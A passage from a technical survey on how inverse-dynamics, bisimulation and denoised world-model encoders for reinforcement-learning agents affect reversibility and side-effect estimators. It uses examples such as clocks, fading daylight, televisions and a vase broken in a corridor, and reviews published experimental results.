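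Both encoders use two labels and predict actions equally well, so neither the training error nor the preference for small encoders can distinguish them. A return test with a one-step deadline can, because the agreement encoder makes leaving the switch alone look irreversible and flipping it look reversible. The agreement encoder works only because the lamp is predictable, so regular clocks carry this risk. Static doesn't, because if the lamp flickered at random, the agreement would also change at random, and the forward model's error would rule out the encoder.

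The original ring of six states, in which the agent must move forward or back at every step, has the same ambiguity. The position alternates between odd and even whatever the agent does, so by the formal definition the odd-or-even part is exogenous and the three-label encoder is correct after all. Neither a longer horizon nor a forward model would separate positions 0 and 3, even though the difference would matter to someone looking for a cup on the turntable.

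A clock that only counts upwards causes a different problem. Levine and colleagues assume that no exogenous state is temporary, because an image seen only at the start of a recording may not provide enough evidence to identify its endogenous state. Every reading of such a clock is temporary, since it never recurs. The cancellation argument still holds, so the clock remains useless for predicting actions, but their theorem no longer guarantees the right label for each frame. In practice, the accuracy of the labels depends heavily on whether the network generalises from earlier clock readings to later ones.

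*Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP using a Single Trajectory* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024), a later paper by the same three researchers, excludes clocks more explicitly. It gives the first bound on how much data this kind of learning needs without resets. Its algorithm, STEEL, repeats a sequence of actions until the agent settles into a loop of endogenous states. It then collects images of each state over many rounds of the loop, spaced far enough apart for the exogenous part to become almost independent of its earlier value. The time this takes is the mixing time, and the amount of data needed grows at most in proportion to it. Unlike passing clouds, a clock has no finite mixing time, because its present reading always determines its later ones.

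STEEL can handle a television that the robot can switch off. Whether the television is on is part of s, the state the robot controls, while the broadcast is part of e, which it doesn't control. Most earlier theory assumes that each image reveals all of e. That assumption fails when the television is off, because the broadcast continues unseen, but STEEL requires only that each image reveal s.

### A trace of daylight

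A trained network will rarely remove the exogenous part completely, and a precedence classifier can make use of very little. In the earlier example of fading evening light, average brightness alone was enough to put neighbouring frames in order 99% of the time. Suppose an encoder reduces this daylight signal to a fraction r of its original strength, while the random noise in the embedding stays as large as the camera noise was. The best possible accuracy on two frames n steps apart is then

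N(2.47 · r · n),

where N is the cumulative normal distribution and 2.47 is the daylight change per step divided by the noise in a difference between two frames.

| Daylight signal left | 1 step apart | 15 steps apart | 60 steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 60% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 51% | 64% | 93% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 51% | 56% |

Removing 99% of the daylight nearly solves the problem for a penalty that compares each frame with the next, but not for one that compares frames far apart. If a robot lifts a cup, dusts the shelf and puts the cup back 60 steps later, a classifier that compares the first frame with the last can still use the remaining daylight to order them correctly 93% of the time. Its score for the restored cup will usually exceed 0.8, the threshold for the penalty in Turf.

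The same calculation explains why a designer should freeze the encoder before training the precedence classifier. Action prediction does not reward strengthening the trace of daylight, but predicting the order of frames strongly rewards it. If both objectives adjust the encoder, daylight will become prominent in the representation again.

Discrete labels offer some protection, because a small trace usually disappears when the program rounds the embedding to the nearest code. Spare codes weaken this protection. In a maze with 68 true states, AC-State used 77 codes, so some states had more than one. If the choice between two codes for the same state depended on the time of day, a precedence classifier could infer the time from the code.

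### Keeping what predicts reward

Bisimulation defines relevance by reward instead of by the agent's actions. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are again bisimilar. An encoder based on this principle gives bisimilar states the same or nearly the same embedding.

For a robot that earns a reward for each cup on the shelf, a bisimulation encoder would keep the cups and discard the television. It would also discard a clock, unless the reward depended on the time, as it would with a six o'clock deadline. An inverse model would discard the clock in both cases. Bisimulation can also keep other things the robot doesn't control, such as rain that affects the reward for closing a window.

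Bisimulation's weakness is its dependence on the reward. Efroni and colleagues point out that if the reward is the same everywhere, all states are bisimilar and the encoder merges them into one. Every frame then matches every other, so a return test counts every action as reversible, including breaking the vase. Rewards in practice are rarely that uninformative. But a reversibility estimator is supposed to catch damage that the reward doesn't measure, so an encoder that keeps only what affects the reward is a poor basis for one.

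### Continuous states and chance

Real robots have joints that move continuously and grippers that slip, so they violate the conditions that states be finite in number and outcomes deterministic. Randomness is the harder of the two for the existing theory to handle. In their survey of earlier guarantees, Levine and colleagues list one algorithm that allows random endogenous dynamics but needs observations already divided into separate variables, which camera images aren't. Another works on images but must be able to reset the world to any observation it has already seen, an ability that would make a reversibility estimator largely unnecessary.

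Recent work on continuous states mostly studies linear systems, where exact analysis is possible. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) uses the model

z_{t+1} = A z_t + B a_t + noise,

in which A describes how the state changes by itself and B how actions push it. Each image corresponds to exactly one z. The analysis treats finding coordinates for z and finding its response to actions as separate problems, and the coordinates remain ambiguous up to a rotation. A rotation preserves distances, so it doesn't disturb a return test on the whole of z. But it can spread the cup and the cloud cover across every coordinate, so nobody can remove the clouds by deleting one number. The model also assumes that z has the same distribution at every step, which excludes a clock that counts upwards and a steadily fading evening.

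Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider (2026) prove in *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* that a recording too limited to determine a whole linear system still determines the dynamics within the part the experiment reached. A robot that has never touched the vase may therefore have a sound model of the cups, but the theorem does not help it model the vase.

*Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (October 2026) gives another linear result, for an encoder inside a world model that predicts embeddings instead of pixels. If the actions are varied enough and an inverse model makes no errors when it works from the encoded start and end of an H-step segment, the encoder discards no direction in which actions can move the state within H steps. This result doesn't rule out an encoder that also keeps the clock, so removing the clock requires something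 extra, such as AC-State's preference for small encoders.

There is even less theory for nonlinear images. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, train an encoder with a one-step inverse model and a forward model, both for continuous actions. They state that none of the guarantees for finite states carry over to this setting. In simulated worlds of moving dots, their embeddings used as many dimensions as the agent could control, even with an uncontrolled dot in view.

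They also prove that if the encoding of an action's result always matches the forward model's prediction, then the predicted effect of two actions in a row is the predicted effect of the first followed by that of the second. So if one action exactly undoes another, the predicted embedding returns to where it started.

The turntable's problem still has a continuous counterpart. An encoder could wrap a long corridor around a circle, so that points ten metres apart get the same embedding. If the robot never moves more than a metre at a time, the action can still be inferred from the embeddings before and after a step, and the forward model can predict the next point on the circle perfectly. Both training errors are zero, yet a robot ten metres down the corridor appears to be back where it started. Ivashkov and colleagues didn't observe this, and their dot positions formed a nearly square grid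 in the embedding. But their objective doesn't rule it out, and doing so would require a longer horizon for the one-step inverse model or some other constraint.

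## Tests of controllability-focused representations under visual distraction

Researchers have tested inverse-dynamics encoders with televisions, colour-changing lamps, passing people and other agents as distractions, and these encoders have usually filtered out the distractions better than the alternatives. However, none of the main experiments connected such an encoder to a reversibility estimator and counted the estimator's false alarms. They measured how well a classifier could read the agent's position from the encoding, whether the agent could plan with it, or how much reward the agent earned. Good results on these measures are encouraging, but an encoder can do well on all of them and still cause errors in a reversibility estimator.

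### Curiosity and changing walls

Inverse-dynamics features became popular as a way to stop curious agents from staring at noise. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) trained an encoder to predict the agent's last action and rewarded the agent for errors in predicting the next embedding. They filled 40% of the agent's view with white noise in a maze from the video game Doom, and the agent still achieved a perfect score. An agent that predicted pixels did much worse, though it had managed the same maze without noise.

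The noise in that test changed regardless of what the agent did. When Burda and colleagues later let the agent change the television channel itself, the television still slowed the agent down, even with the same kind of features.

*Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to testing whether an agent can recognise a return to an earlier state. Its agent stores the embedding of every frame in the current episode and earns a smaller bonus when the current embedding is near the stored ones, so the bonus depends on recognising places it has already visited. In a maze whose walls changed colour at random at every step, the agent learned to explore with inverse-dynamics embeddings but not with embeddings from an untrained network.

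This suggests that a return test using such embeddings could recognise an earlier position despite independent noise. The result isn't evidence about clocks or fading light, because random colours contain no information about the order of frames.

### A robot arm in front of a television

Lamb and colleagues tested AC-State, their multi-step inverse method, on a physical robot arm. The arm moved between positions on a 3 × 3 grid with walls between some of the cells. At each step it took a random action, either moving in one of four directions or staying put, and a camera took a picture after each move. The team collected 14,000 samples in six hours.

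A large screen behind the arm played a looped video at double speed. The scene also included four drinking-bird toys, a colour-changing lamp, flashing lights and people moving about. The researchers trained several encoders on the images, then trained a classifier to predict the arm's true position from each encoding. They also compared the transitions between learned labels with the arm's true movements.

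| Training objective | Positions read correctly | Error in learned transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the image | 20.8% | 82.2% |
| Predict the next image | 21.3% | 76.4% |
| Contrastive | 33.1% | 66.1% |
| One-step inverse | 86.8% | 16.6% |
| AC-State | 99.8% | 0.5% |

The one-step model also ignored the distractions, but it merged the three positions in the middle row, as the theory predicts for this grid. A return test using its labels could report that the arm was back on the left when it was on the right. If the merger had been complete and the arm had spent equal time in each position, no classifier could have identified more than 7/9 (78%) of the positions correctly. The one-step model's 86.8% accuracy suggests that its encoding still contained some information about which of the three positions the arm was in.

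AC-State's exact accuracy was 99.83%. If errors are independent and each position has one label, a return test that compares two frames would miss about 0.34% of genuine returns. This would be an excellent false-alarm rate, but the accuracy figure doesn't show whether each position had only one label.

The experiment also included a one-way change, in which the researchers moved or removed the distracting objects during the last half hour. If the accuracy figure covers the whole recording, AC-State got the position wrong in only about 24 frames. Even if all of these came from the last half hour, it would have been right about 98% of the time in that period. The encoder was presumably trained on images from both arrangements, though, so this doesn't test how it handles changes made to the room after training.

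Lamb and colleagues also trained a second network to redraw the camera image from the encoding. This network redrew the arm in the right position and left the television and the coloured lights blank. The result shows that the encoding contained little information about them, but it doesn't rule out a small trace that a precedence classifier could use. A network trained to minimise squared error draws something close to the average picture when its input is only weakly informative, so a 1% trace of daylight would be almost invisible in a redrawn image.

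The arm can move from any position to any other, so any move that a reversibility estimator flagged as irreversible would have been a false positive. AC-State also provides a table of transitions between labels, which the researchers could have used to calculate φ_K for every label and action. This would have directly measured spurious irreversibility on a physical robot.

### Spare labels in a maze

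Neither score in the table shows whether an encoder gives the same position two labels, for example one by day and one by night. The classifier can learn that both labels mean the same place, and the comparison of transitions converts labels into true positions before calculating the error. But a return test compares the labels themselves, so it would wrongly report a failure to return whenever the arm came back to the same position but received the other label.

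In another experiment, Lamb and colleagues put nine mazes side by side in one image, with the agent in one and a randomly moving agent in each of the others. With 68 positions per maze, the other eight agents have about 4.6 × 10^14 possible arrangements, so a return test on whole images would almost never find a match. Some of the agent's actions sent it back to its starting point, which made it hard to explore far by moving at random.

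AC-State planned routes to positions it had rarely visited. With 25,000 samples, it found all 68 positions and learned the transitions between them without error. The contrastive and reconstruction methods each found 20 positions, and the method that predicted the next image found 25. A random policy reached at most a quarter of the 68 positions.

Lamb and colleagues also varied how many labels AC-State could use.

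| Labels available | Positions explored | Error in learned transitions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80.9% | 25.4% |
| 60 | 97.1% | 8.7% |
| 70 | 98.5% | 4.4% |
| 80 | 100% | 0.0% |

AC-State needed more labels than there were positions to work perfectly, and after 20,000 samples it used 77 labels for 68 positions. Suppose nine positions had two labels each and the encoder picked each label equally often. If the agent visited all positions equally, two visits to the same position would receive different labels in 9/68 × 1/2, or 6.6%, of cases. A return test could therefore raise a false alarm on about one return in 15, even though the reported transition error was zero.

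If the label is chosen at random, the agent can wait or keep coming back until the labels match, but waiting a few steps won't help if the choice depends on the time of day.

Too few labels cause the opposite mistake. When the agent had 50 labels for the 55 positions it explored, some positions had to share a label, so a return test would sometimes report a return that hadn't happened. A designer who doesn't know the number of states in advance therefore has to choose between risking false alarms with too many labels and missing damage with too few.

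### What remained in the encoding of a house

In their third experiment, Lamb and colleagues measured directly how much irrelevant information remained. An agent moved through a simulated house built from images of a real one, while the camera moved up and down at random between three heights. After training each encoder on 20,000 steps, they measured how accurately the camera height could be predicted from the encoding. If the accuracy was E per cent, the score for ignoring the camera was

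1 − (E − 33.3)/66.7.

A score of 1 means the prediction was no better than chance, and a score of 0.9 means it was right 40% of the time. AC-State scored highest on this measure and on identifying the agent's location. The encoders trained by reconstruction, next-image prediction and contrastive learning captured the location but also kept the camera height.

They also divided the number of true states by the number of discovered states, a ratio that falls when an encoder uses unnecessary labels. AC-State also had the best ratio. Together, these measures are more useful for a return test than accuracy alone because they can reveal both irrelevant information and unnecessary labels.

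The "action" that the network was trained to predict was the agent's next location. This effectively gave the network the agent's position, which a robot with actions such as "forward" and "left" would have to infer. The camera height also changed at random rather than drifting. A better test for precedence estimators would be to predict the time from the encoding, scored the same way.

### Planning a way to another state

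Levine and colleagues measured something closer to reachability. They counted a training run as successful if the agent could use the resulting encoder for open-loop planning, choosing all its actions in advance and carrying them out without looking at new images. If the encoder merges two rooms, the plan may end in the wrong one.

In the nine-maze environment, AC-State and the corrected method, ACDF, each succeeded in all 20 runs. The correction, which made a large difference in the periodic maze, therefore didn't reduce performance where AC-State already worked. These results are for tuned settings, and 20 successes in 20 runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

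Another experiment simulated four worlds with ten possible observations each, small enough for the program to consider every possible encoder. Any mistakes therefore came from limited data rather than poor training. ACDF handled the periodic examples, and it needed shorter gaps between observations and less data than AC-State, even in a control world that AC-State could learn.

The planning test would become a reversibility test if the agent took an action, planned a way back and carried out the plan. Success would show that the agent could recover and that its encoder was good enough to plan the return. But the theory behind both methods assumes that the agent can get from any controllable state to any other. Environments that meet this assumption can reveal false alarms, but they can't test whether an estimator would recognise an irreversible change.

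*Sensorimotor World Models*, by Ivashkov and colleagues, includes a similar planning test on four simulated tasks. The program received a starting image and a goal image from 25 steps later in the same recording, and had 50 steps to reach the goal. The paper compares its inverse-dynamics method with SIGReg, which makes the distribution of embeddings resemble a bell curve so that they don't all become the same. The two methods did about equally well on three tasks. On the fourth, moving a cube with a gripper, the inverse-dynamics method succeeded 84% of the time and SIGReg 59%.

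They describe no added distractions in these four tasks, so the 84% doesn't show that the method copes with a changing room. The planning program also had to reach a frame later than its starting one every time. Swapping the start and goal images would test whether it can return to the earlier frame. Setting aside the tolerance for counting a success, the success rate would then be a lower bound on the average chance of returning within 50 steps, because a better planner might succeed more often.

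Planning success is also easier to achieve than a reliable return test. In these experiments, the simulator checked whether the agent had reached the goal, so the embedding only had to guide the agent there. A return test uses the embedding to determine whether the agent has returned.

### Reading a quantity and measuring a distance

Ivashkov and colleagues also trained small networks to read physical quantities from the embeddings. Even with no distraction, the inverse-dynamics embeddings lost some information in a task about pushing a T-shaped block. Networks reading them explained 98.8% of the variation in the agent's position but only 88.2% of the variation in the block's orientation. With SIGReg embeddings, the figure for orientation was 98.7%, so the inverse-dynamics method left about nine times as much of this variation unexplained.

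The difference could lead a return test to accept the block as restored when it is still slightly turned. But a perfect reading wouldn't guarantee a good return test, because a network that reads an embedding can amplify a weak signal that an ordinary distance would leave weak.

Suppose the robot's position varies by 10 units in the embedding and the cup's position by 0.1. A classifier might recover both positions perfectly, but moving the cup would hardly change the distance between two embeddings. A leftover daylight signal that varies by 0.2 would change it more. This could happen in practice because, as Ivashkov and colleagues point out, their encoder is free to stretch some dimensions and shrink others.

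Their tests with distractions used much simpler images. In the world of moving dots, the encoder ignored the uncontrolled dot, which moved up to 16 pixels in each direction at every step on a canvas 64 pixels wide. The training objective favours ignoring this dot, because encoding its unpredictable position makes the next embedding harder to predict and doesn't help to identify the action.

A clock wouldn't have the same effect, because its next reading is predictable. Adding a second dot that moves steadily across the canvas would test whether the encoder also discards predictable motion.

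In another experiment, the image contained a triangle that moved and turned. When the actions controlled only its position, a network trained to redraw the image produced a round blur in the right place. When the actions also controlled its rotation, the network drew a sharp triangle. The encoder therefore kept different information about the same object depending on what the agent could control.

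The weight on the inverse-dynamics term needed careful tuning. The best weight ranged from 0.1 to 30 across the four planning tasks. A weight of 0.1 was best for moving between two rooms, but on the robot-arm task it made the encoder give nearly every image the same embedding, and performance fell to nearly random. This encoder would still score very well on a test that measured only false alarms.

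### Learning tasks from recordings

In *Agent-Controller Representations*, Islam, Tomar and colleagues (2022) introduced ACRO, which uses a multi-step inverse model for offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from recorded data. Their recordings included background images, videos and other agents. They report that existing representation methods can fail when the noise is complex and changes over time, and that ACRO greatly outperforms them without using rewards to train the encoder.

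Islam and colleagues tested time-dependent noise, which is the relevant kind here, but they mainly measured task reward. A policy can earn a high reward even if its encoder encodes the clock, because the policy can learn to ignore that part of the embedding. A precedence classifier trained on the same embedding would learn to rely on the clock. A high reward therefore shows that the embedding contains what the task needs, but not that the encoder has removed everything else.

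A policy can also earn high reward when its representation is missing information. *Inverse Dynamics Pretraining Learns Good Representations for Multitask Imitation* (Brandfonbrener, Nachum and Bruna, 2023) compared five training objectives on six sets of simulated demonstrations of tasks such as opening doors and moving objects. Each encoder first learned from many demonstrations, and a small policy then learned a task from a few more. Only one-step inverse dynamics consistently did better than training from scratch on pixels.

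Brandfonbrener and colleagues also tried adding information from several steps and found little difference on their simulated tasks. On the robot arm, though, the multi-step objective raised accuracy from 86.8% to 99.8%. The simulated tasks may not have had positions that a one-step model would merge, or the encoder may have merged some states that the policy didn't need to distinguish. Either explanation fits the success rates, but a return test would work in the first case and might fail in the second.

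### Learning actions from video

An inverse model needs a record of the agent's actions, which most videos don't include. Schmidt and Jiang (2024), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, try to infer the actions. Their method, LAPO, compresses the change between two frames into a short code, called a latent action, and later learns how these codes correspond to real actions.

Distractions are a serious problem for this approach. The proof that inverse models can ignore the television relies on recorded actions that don't affect the television. Without those recordings, nothing distinguishes a channel change from a moved cup, and the code might need to represent either. In the earlier greyscale example, a slight brightening changed the image more than a moved object did, so a very short code would reduce its error more by recording the light than the object.

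In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) confirmed that LAPO performs poorly under visual distraction, using tasks from the Distracting Control Suite. A modified version improved the latent actions eightfold, measured by how well a linear model could predict the true actions from them. When they also provided true action labels for as little as 2.5% of the data, performance on the final tasks improved 4.2 times on average.

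This negative result matters for precedence estimators because part of their appeal is that they don't need action labels. In principle, they could learn from any video of people dropping vases and putting away cups. Adding an inverse-dynamics encoder to remove the clock would mean giving up much of this data, or at least labelling some of it.

Ivashkov and colleagues warn that even with recorded actions, an encoder may keep an uncontrollable distraction that is correlated with the agent's actions. An experiment in which the agent acts at random can't reveal this weakness.

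### Rewards, masks and denoised models

Other methods ignore distractions without predicting actions. In *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2021) trained an encoder using bisimulation. They tested it on simulated control tasks with moving shapes or natural videos in the background, and on a simulated highway. They report that on the highway the encoder learned to ignore clouds, weather and time of day.

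Time of day causes errors in precedence estimators, so this result is promising. But the encoder still depends on the reward, so a return test based on the encoder could miss a broken vase that didn't affect the reward.

*Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) learns a world model with separate parts for information the agent can control and information it can't, and keeps only what is both controllable and relevant to reward. The paper tests the method on control tasks and a robot's desk with added distractions, measuring task performance and how well the encoding predicts joint positions. Lamb and colleagues point out that this kind of method must learn to model the distraction before it can discard it. That may be reasonable for a lamp but difficult for a television, whose pictures are much more complicated than the robot's movements.

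*MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2024) trains a small network to mask distracting pixels before they reach the rest of the agent. The network learns only from the reward and adds 0.2% to the number of parameters. In tests that again measured task performance, the method did as well as or better than the leading alternatives, both on simulated tasks with changing backgrounds and on a physical robot arm.

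A mask could help a return test considerably. Suppose it hides everything in the 84 × 84 image except a white 5 × 5 object. If the room brightens by 0.1, and the camera can still register the change on the object, the squared distance increases by only 0.25 (25 × 0.01) instead of 70.6. Moving the object can still increase it by as much as 50, so a single tolerance can easily separate movement from the lighting change.

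The same mask would help a precedence classifier much less. With the earlier camera noise and fading light, the brightness of those 25 pixels orders neighbouring frames correctly only 56% of the time, but the accuracy rises to 99% for frames 15 steps apart and above 99.9% for frames 60 steps apart. A classifier that compared the room before and after a chore could therefore still infer which frame came first from the brightness of the cup.

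## What controllability-focused representations leave out

Inverse-dynamics encoders reduce false alarms by discarding information, but they can also discard information about damage that a reversibility estimator should report. An example with a three-cell corridor and one vase shows how this happens.

### A vase at the end of a corridor

The cells are L, M and R, from left to right. The robot can move left or right, and it stays in place if it hits a wall. A vase stands in R and breaks permanently the first time the robot enters that cell. The corridor has five endogenous states, because the robot can be in L or M with the vase intact, or in L, M or R with the vase broken.

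Suppose the robot starts in M with the vase intact, moves right and then moves left. It is back in M, but the vase is permanently broken, so φ_K for moving right is 0 however large K is.

For a one-step inverse model, the robot's position is enough to work out the action.

| Cell before | Cell after | Action |
|---|---|---|
| L | L | Left |
| L | M | Right |
| M | L | Left |
| M | R | Right |
| R | M | Left |
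| R | R | Right |

Each pair of cells goes with only one action, so an encoder with one label per cell predicts every action perfectly. No encoder with two labels can do this, so three is the minimum, and a preference for small encoders allows the vase to disappear. (Two odder encoders with three labels also make no errors, and both give M a new label once the vase is broken. Training has no reason to prefer them.)

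With one label per cell, the robot goes from M to R and back to M in two steps, so the estimator gives moving right a score of 1 and reports the breakage as fully reversible. Adding a forward model doesn't help, because the robot's cell and its action always determine its next cell. The objective of Ivashkov and colleagues, which uses both models, could therefore reach zero error in this corridor without representing the vase.

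A gap of two steps changes this. Suppose one frame shows the robot in M with the vase intact, and a frame from two steps later shows it in M again. The robot went left first if the vase is still intact, and right first if it is broken. The robot's position alone leaves these two actions equally likely, so a multi-step encoder that minimises its error must also encode the vase's condition. With a horizon of three steps, all five states need their own labels, and a return test on those labels correctly reports that the robot never gets back.

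This only works if the recordings contain enough intact vases. A robot that moves at random has an even chance of breaking the vase each time it is in M. On average it is in M with an intact vase twice per recording, counting the start, and half of those times it is in M again two steps later. For frames two steps apart, seeing the vase therefore reduces the prediction error by about one bit per recording, regardless of the recording's length. In a single recording of 14,000 samples, like the one from the robot arm, one bit is negligible. If somebody replaced the vase after every ten steps, the reduction would be about 0.1 bit for each pair of frames.

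Even that reduction in error might be too small in practice. In theory, any reduction is enough for the encoder to keep the vase's condition, because AC-State prefers small encoders only among those with the lowest error. But Lamb and colleagues used a penalty on information instead, so the reduction has to outweigh the penalty. In the ten-step recordings, storing the vase's condition takes about 0.7 bits per frame, or 1.4 bits for a pair. If the penalty had more than about 7% of the weight of the prediction error, training at this gap would favour discarding the vase's condition.

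### The bounded-diameter condition

One condition of AC-State's guarantee is a bounded diameter, meaning that any endogenous state can be reached from any other in at most D steps. The corridor violates this condition because no path leads from a broken vase to an intact one.

The condition has an awkward consequence. Suppose the robot takes action a in state s and ends up in s′. The theory also assumes that each action has one certain outcome, so the robot can follow the shortest path from s′ back to s, which takes at most D steps. Therefore

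φ_{D+1}(s, a) = 1 for every state s and every action a.

The guarantee applies only to worlds in which every action is reversible, so a correct estimator there would never report an irreversible one. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge this restriction and give the example of a robot that becomes permanently stuck or damaged.

The coverage condition also rules out the vase case, because it requires the robot to keep visiting every endogenous state. Once the vase breaks, the robot can never return to the states where it was intact, so their share of a long recording shrinks towards zero.

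Part of the argument seems to hold without these conditions. The cancellation that makes the clock useless for predicting actions does not depend on the diameter. The proof that the encoder must separate two states compares states that the robot can reach from a common starting point in the same number of steps, such as M with an intact vase and M with a broken one. The comparison still works for this pair as long as the recordings include both outcomes often enough, which in practice requires many recordings that each start with an intact vase.

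The restriction remains in later work on learning from a single recording. Levine and colleagues corrected the horizon but still assumed a bounded diameter D, and their limit of 2D² + D steps isn't finite if D is infinite. Their later algorithm, STEEL, learns from repeated loops, and no loop can pass through a state that the robot can't revisit.

The older algorithm of Efroni and colleagues suits the corridor better because it resets the agent before each sequence of actions. If every reset includes a new vase, the sequences "left, right" and "right, left" end in different images, so the algorithm distinguishes the two outcomes. Such resets are easy in a simulator but expensive in a real living room, where broken vases have to be replaced.

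### What belongs in the endogenous state

The endogenous state can include things the agent can't change, such as a person in the robot's way. Lamb and colleagues explain why using an example with six variables. The action directly affects only the first. The second depends on the first and third, and the third depends on the fourth. The fifth and sixth evolve separately from the rest. The smallest endogenous state contains the first four, because the third and fourth influence the second, which the agent controls through the first.

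An encoder can therefore lose a fact either because it doesn't belong in the endogenous state or because training failed to keep it.

| Fact | Does it belong in the endogenous state? | When an inverse model can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| A red traffic light | No, since it doesn't physically stop the car | Even with perfect training |
| The time of the rubbish collection | No, since it doesn't affect how the robot moves | Even with perfect training |
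| The battery level | Yes, since an empty battery stops the robot | When the charge lasts longer than the training horizon |
| A vase the robot broke | Yes | With a one-step model, or when breakages are rare in the recordings |
| Water damage from a pipe the robot loosened | Yes | When the damage appears after the training horizon |
| A vase a child broke and the robot could have moved | Yes | When the robot never moved it in the recordings |

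Controllability-focused representations can also omit colour. Lamb and colleagues describe a robot arm with a red block and a blue block. The endogenous state includes the blocks' positions and weights but not their colours, so the encoding may not be enough for the task of fetching the red one. An encoder that made the two blocks look identical would also treat swapping them as no change.

The battery charge can cause errors whether or not the encoder represents it. Suppose the battery loses one unit per step whatever the robot does. With a horizon of K steps, knowing the charge helps to predict actions only if the battery runs out within K steps, so a multi-step model can merge all levels from K upwards. The forward model of Levine and colleagues would separate them again. If the encoder merges the levels, the estimator may classify a trip as reversible when the robot can't get back. If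 the encoder keeps them separate and there is no charger, the robot can never return to its earlier charge, so every action scores as irreversible. The estimator should use the charge to predict whether the robot can get back, without requiring the charge itself to be restored.

### Controllable and relevant

*Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes what an agent can control from what affects its reward, using the example of a person who opens a curtain to let in as much sunlight as possible. The curtain is controllable and affects the goal. Opening it also scares away a bird outside, but this makes no difference to the sunlight. The weather affects the sunlight but is beyond the person's control, and a distant plane is neither controllable nor relevant to the goal.

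They compare which of these four things different approaches keep. Their own method has two variants.

| Approach | Curtain | Bird | Weather | Plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the image | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Bisimulation | Kept | Dropped | Kept | Dropped |
| Denoised MDP, dropping what is uncontrollable | Kept | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| Denoised MDP, also dropping what doesn't affect reward | Kept | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |

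A reversibility estimator most needs information about things the agent can affect but the reward ignores, such as the bird affected by the person's action. A vase broken while tidying is the same kind of side effect if the reward counts only cups. Wang and colleagues used the variant that keeps this information in their experiments because the other took longer to train and sometimes performed worse. A designer of a safety measure should choose the same variant because it keeps track of side effects.

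They also give a condition under which an agent can ignore the weather without losing reward. Let x be the part of the world that the agent's actions affect and y a part that evolves by itself without influencing x. If the reward is a sum, r(x) + r(y), then the expected total of r(y) is the same for every policy, so the best policy depends only on x. The hailstone that cracks the window pane meets this condition if the robot can do nothing to protect the pane.

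In the traffic light example, the reward is not the sum of one number for the car's position and another for the light's colour. Suppose a car earns 0 for waiting, 1 for crossing on green and −10 for crossing on red. Crossing is better than waiting by 1 on green and worse by 10 on red, but in a sum the difference would be the same for both colours. Rubbish collection is similar, because taking the bin out is useful only before the lorry comes.

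*Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) criticises *Denoised MDPs* for tending to overlook factors that are unrelated to control but might still influence the reward. This is too harsh in theory, since a model that discarded the traffic light would predict the reward badly and training would correct it. But training also penalises the information that the model keeps, so it could still discard a light that seldom affects the reward. An inverse model isn't trained to predict reward at all, so nothing in its objective would make it keep the traffic light.

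### Damage that the recordings don't show

If no vase breaks in the recordings, the vase's condition is the same in every frame and can't help predict anything. Training then does little to determine how the encoder represents its first image of a broken vase. Careful data collection makes this worse, because a robot that avoids damage during training produces no examples of it.

If the robot always keeps well away from people, they too look like moving scenery that never affects it. One aim of the robot-arm experiment by Lamb and colleagues was to ignore people in the background. That is right for people across the room, but an encoder trained only on such people might also ignore someone who steps within reach of the arm.

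Detecting delayed damage requires a long horizon. If the robot loosens a pipe behind a cupboard and the floor warps 500 steps later, a model trained on gaps of up to 20 steps never gets a pair of frames that spans both the cause and the effect. Lengthening the horizon has limited benefit, because many other actions come in between. In the corridor, if the robot is back in M two steps after the start and the vase is broken, the robot must have gone right first. If we know only that the vase is broken ten steps after the start, the odds that the robot went right first are 55 to 45.

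An encoder that looks at one frame at a time also misses anything that depends on motion. Ivashkov and colleagues note that their encoder can't capture velocity. A cup rolling towards the edge of a table can look the same as a cup at rest, so the estimator may score the moment as harmless even though the cup is about to fall.

Some damage comes from what the robot failed to do. Suppose a child pulls a vase off a low table, and the robot could have put the vase on a shelf beforehand. If the robot sometimes did so in the recordings, whether the vase broke depended on the robot's actions, and training encourages a multi-step encoder to keep that information. If it never did, the vase broke equally often whatever the robot did, and the encoder can discard the information. An inaction baseline wouldn't flag this harm either, since the vase also breaks when the robot does nothing.

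### When the agent causes the nuisance

So far the encoder has discarded too much. It can also keep too much, because some irrelevant changes are the agent's own doing.

Suppose the robot has a remote control that switches the television to one of 30 pictures at random, and the picture stays until the next press. If two frames show different pictures, the robot must have pressed the button in between, so the picture helps to predict its actions. The encoder has to distinguish all 30 pictures, because if it merged two of them, a press that switched between those two would look like no press. To return to its earlier state, the robot must therefore bring back the earlier picture. The chance of doing so is 1/30 with one press and 29% within ten presses. If each press produces new static instead, the earlier picture never returns. The estimator therefore reports spurious irreversibility even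 when the encoder works perfectly.

Wang and colleagues tested a milder version of this in a simulated scene with a robot arm, a desk and a large television playing natural videos. A button on the desk shifted the television's hue, and the agent earned its reward for turning the picture green. Images reconstructed from the retained part of their model changed only with the arm, the button, a desk light that the button also controlled, and the greenness of the screen. The model treated the video content, camera movement and room lighting as noise. It could separate the hue from the video because the hue responds to the button in a repeatable way, which a random picture doesn't.

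A robot arm's shadow depends on both the arm's position and the sun's. An arm 40 cm high casts a 40 cm shadow when the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon and a 69 cm shadow when it is at 30 degrees. Because the shadow moves with the arm, an inverse model can use the shadow's tip to infer which way the arm moved. The sun barely moves between adjacent frames, so this shortcut adds almost no error to a one-step model. But if the arm returns to the same position later in the afternoon, when the sun has dropped from 45 to 30 degrees, its shadow is 29 cm longer. A return test may then report that the arm hasn't returned, and a precedence classifier can infer the time from the shadow's length.

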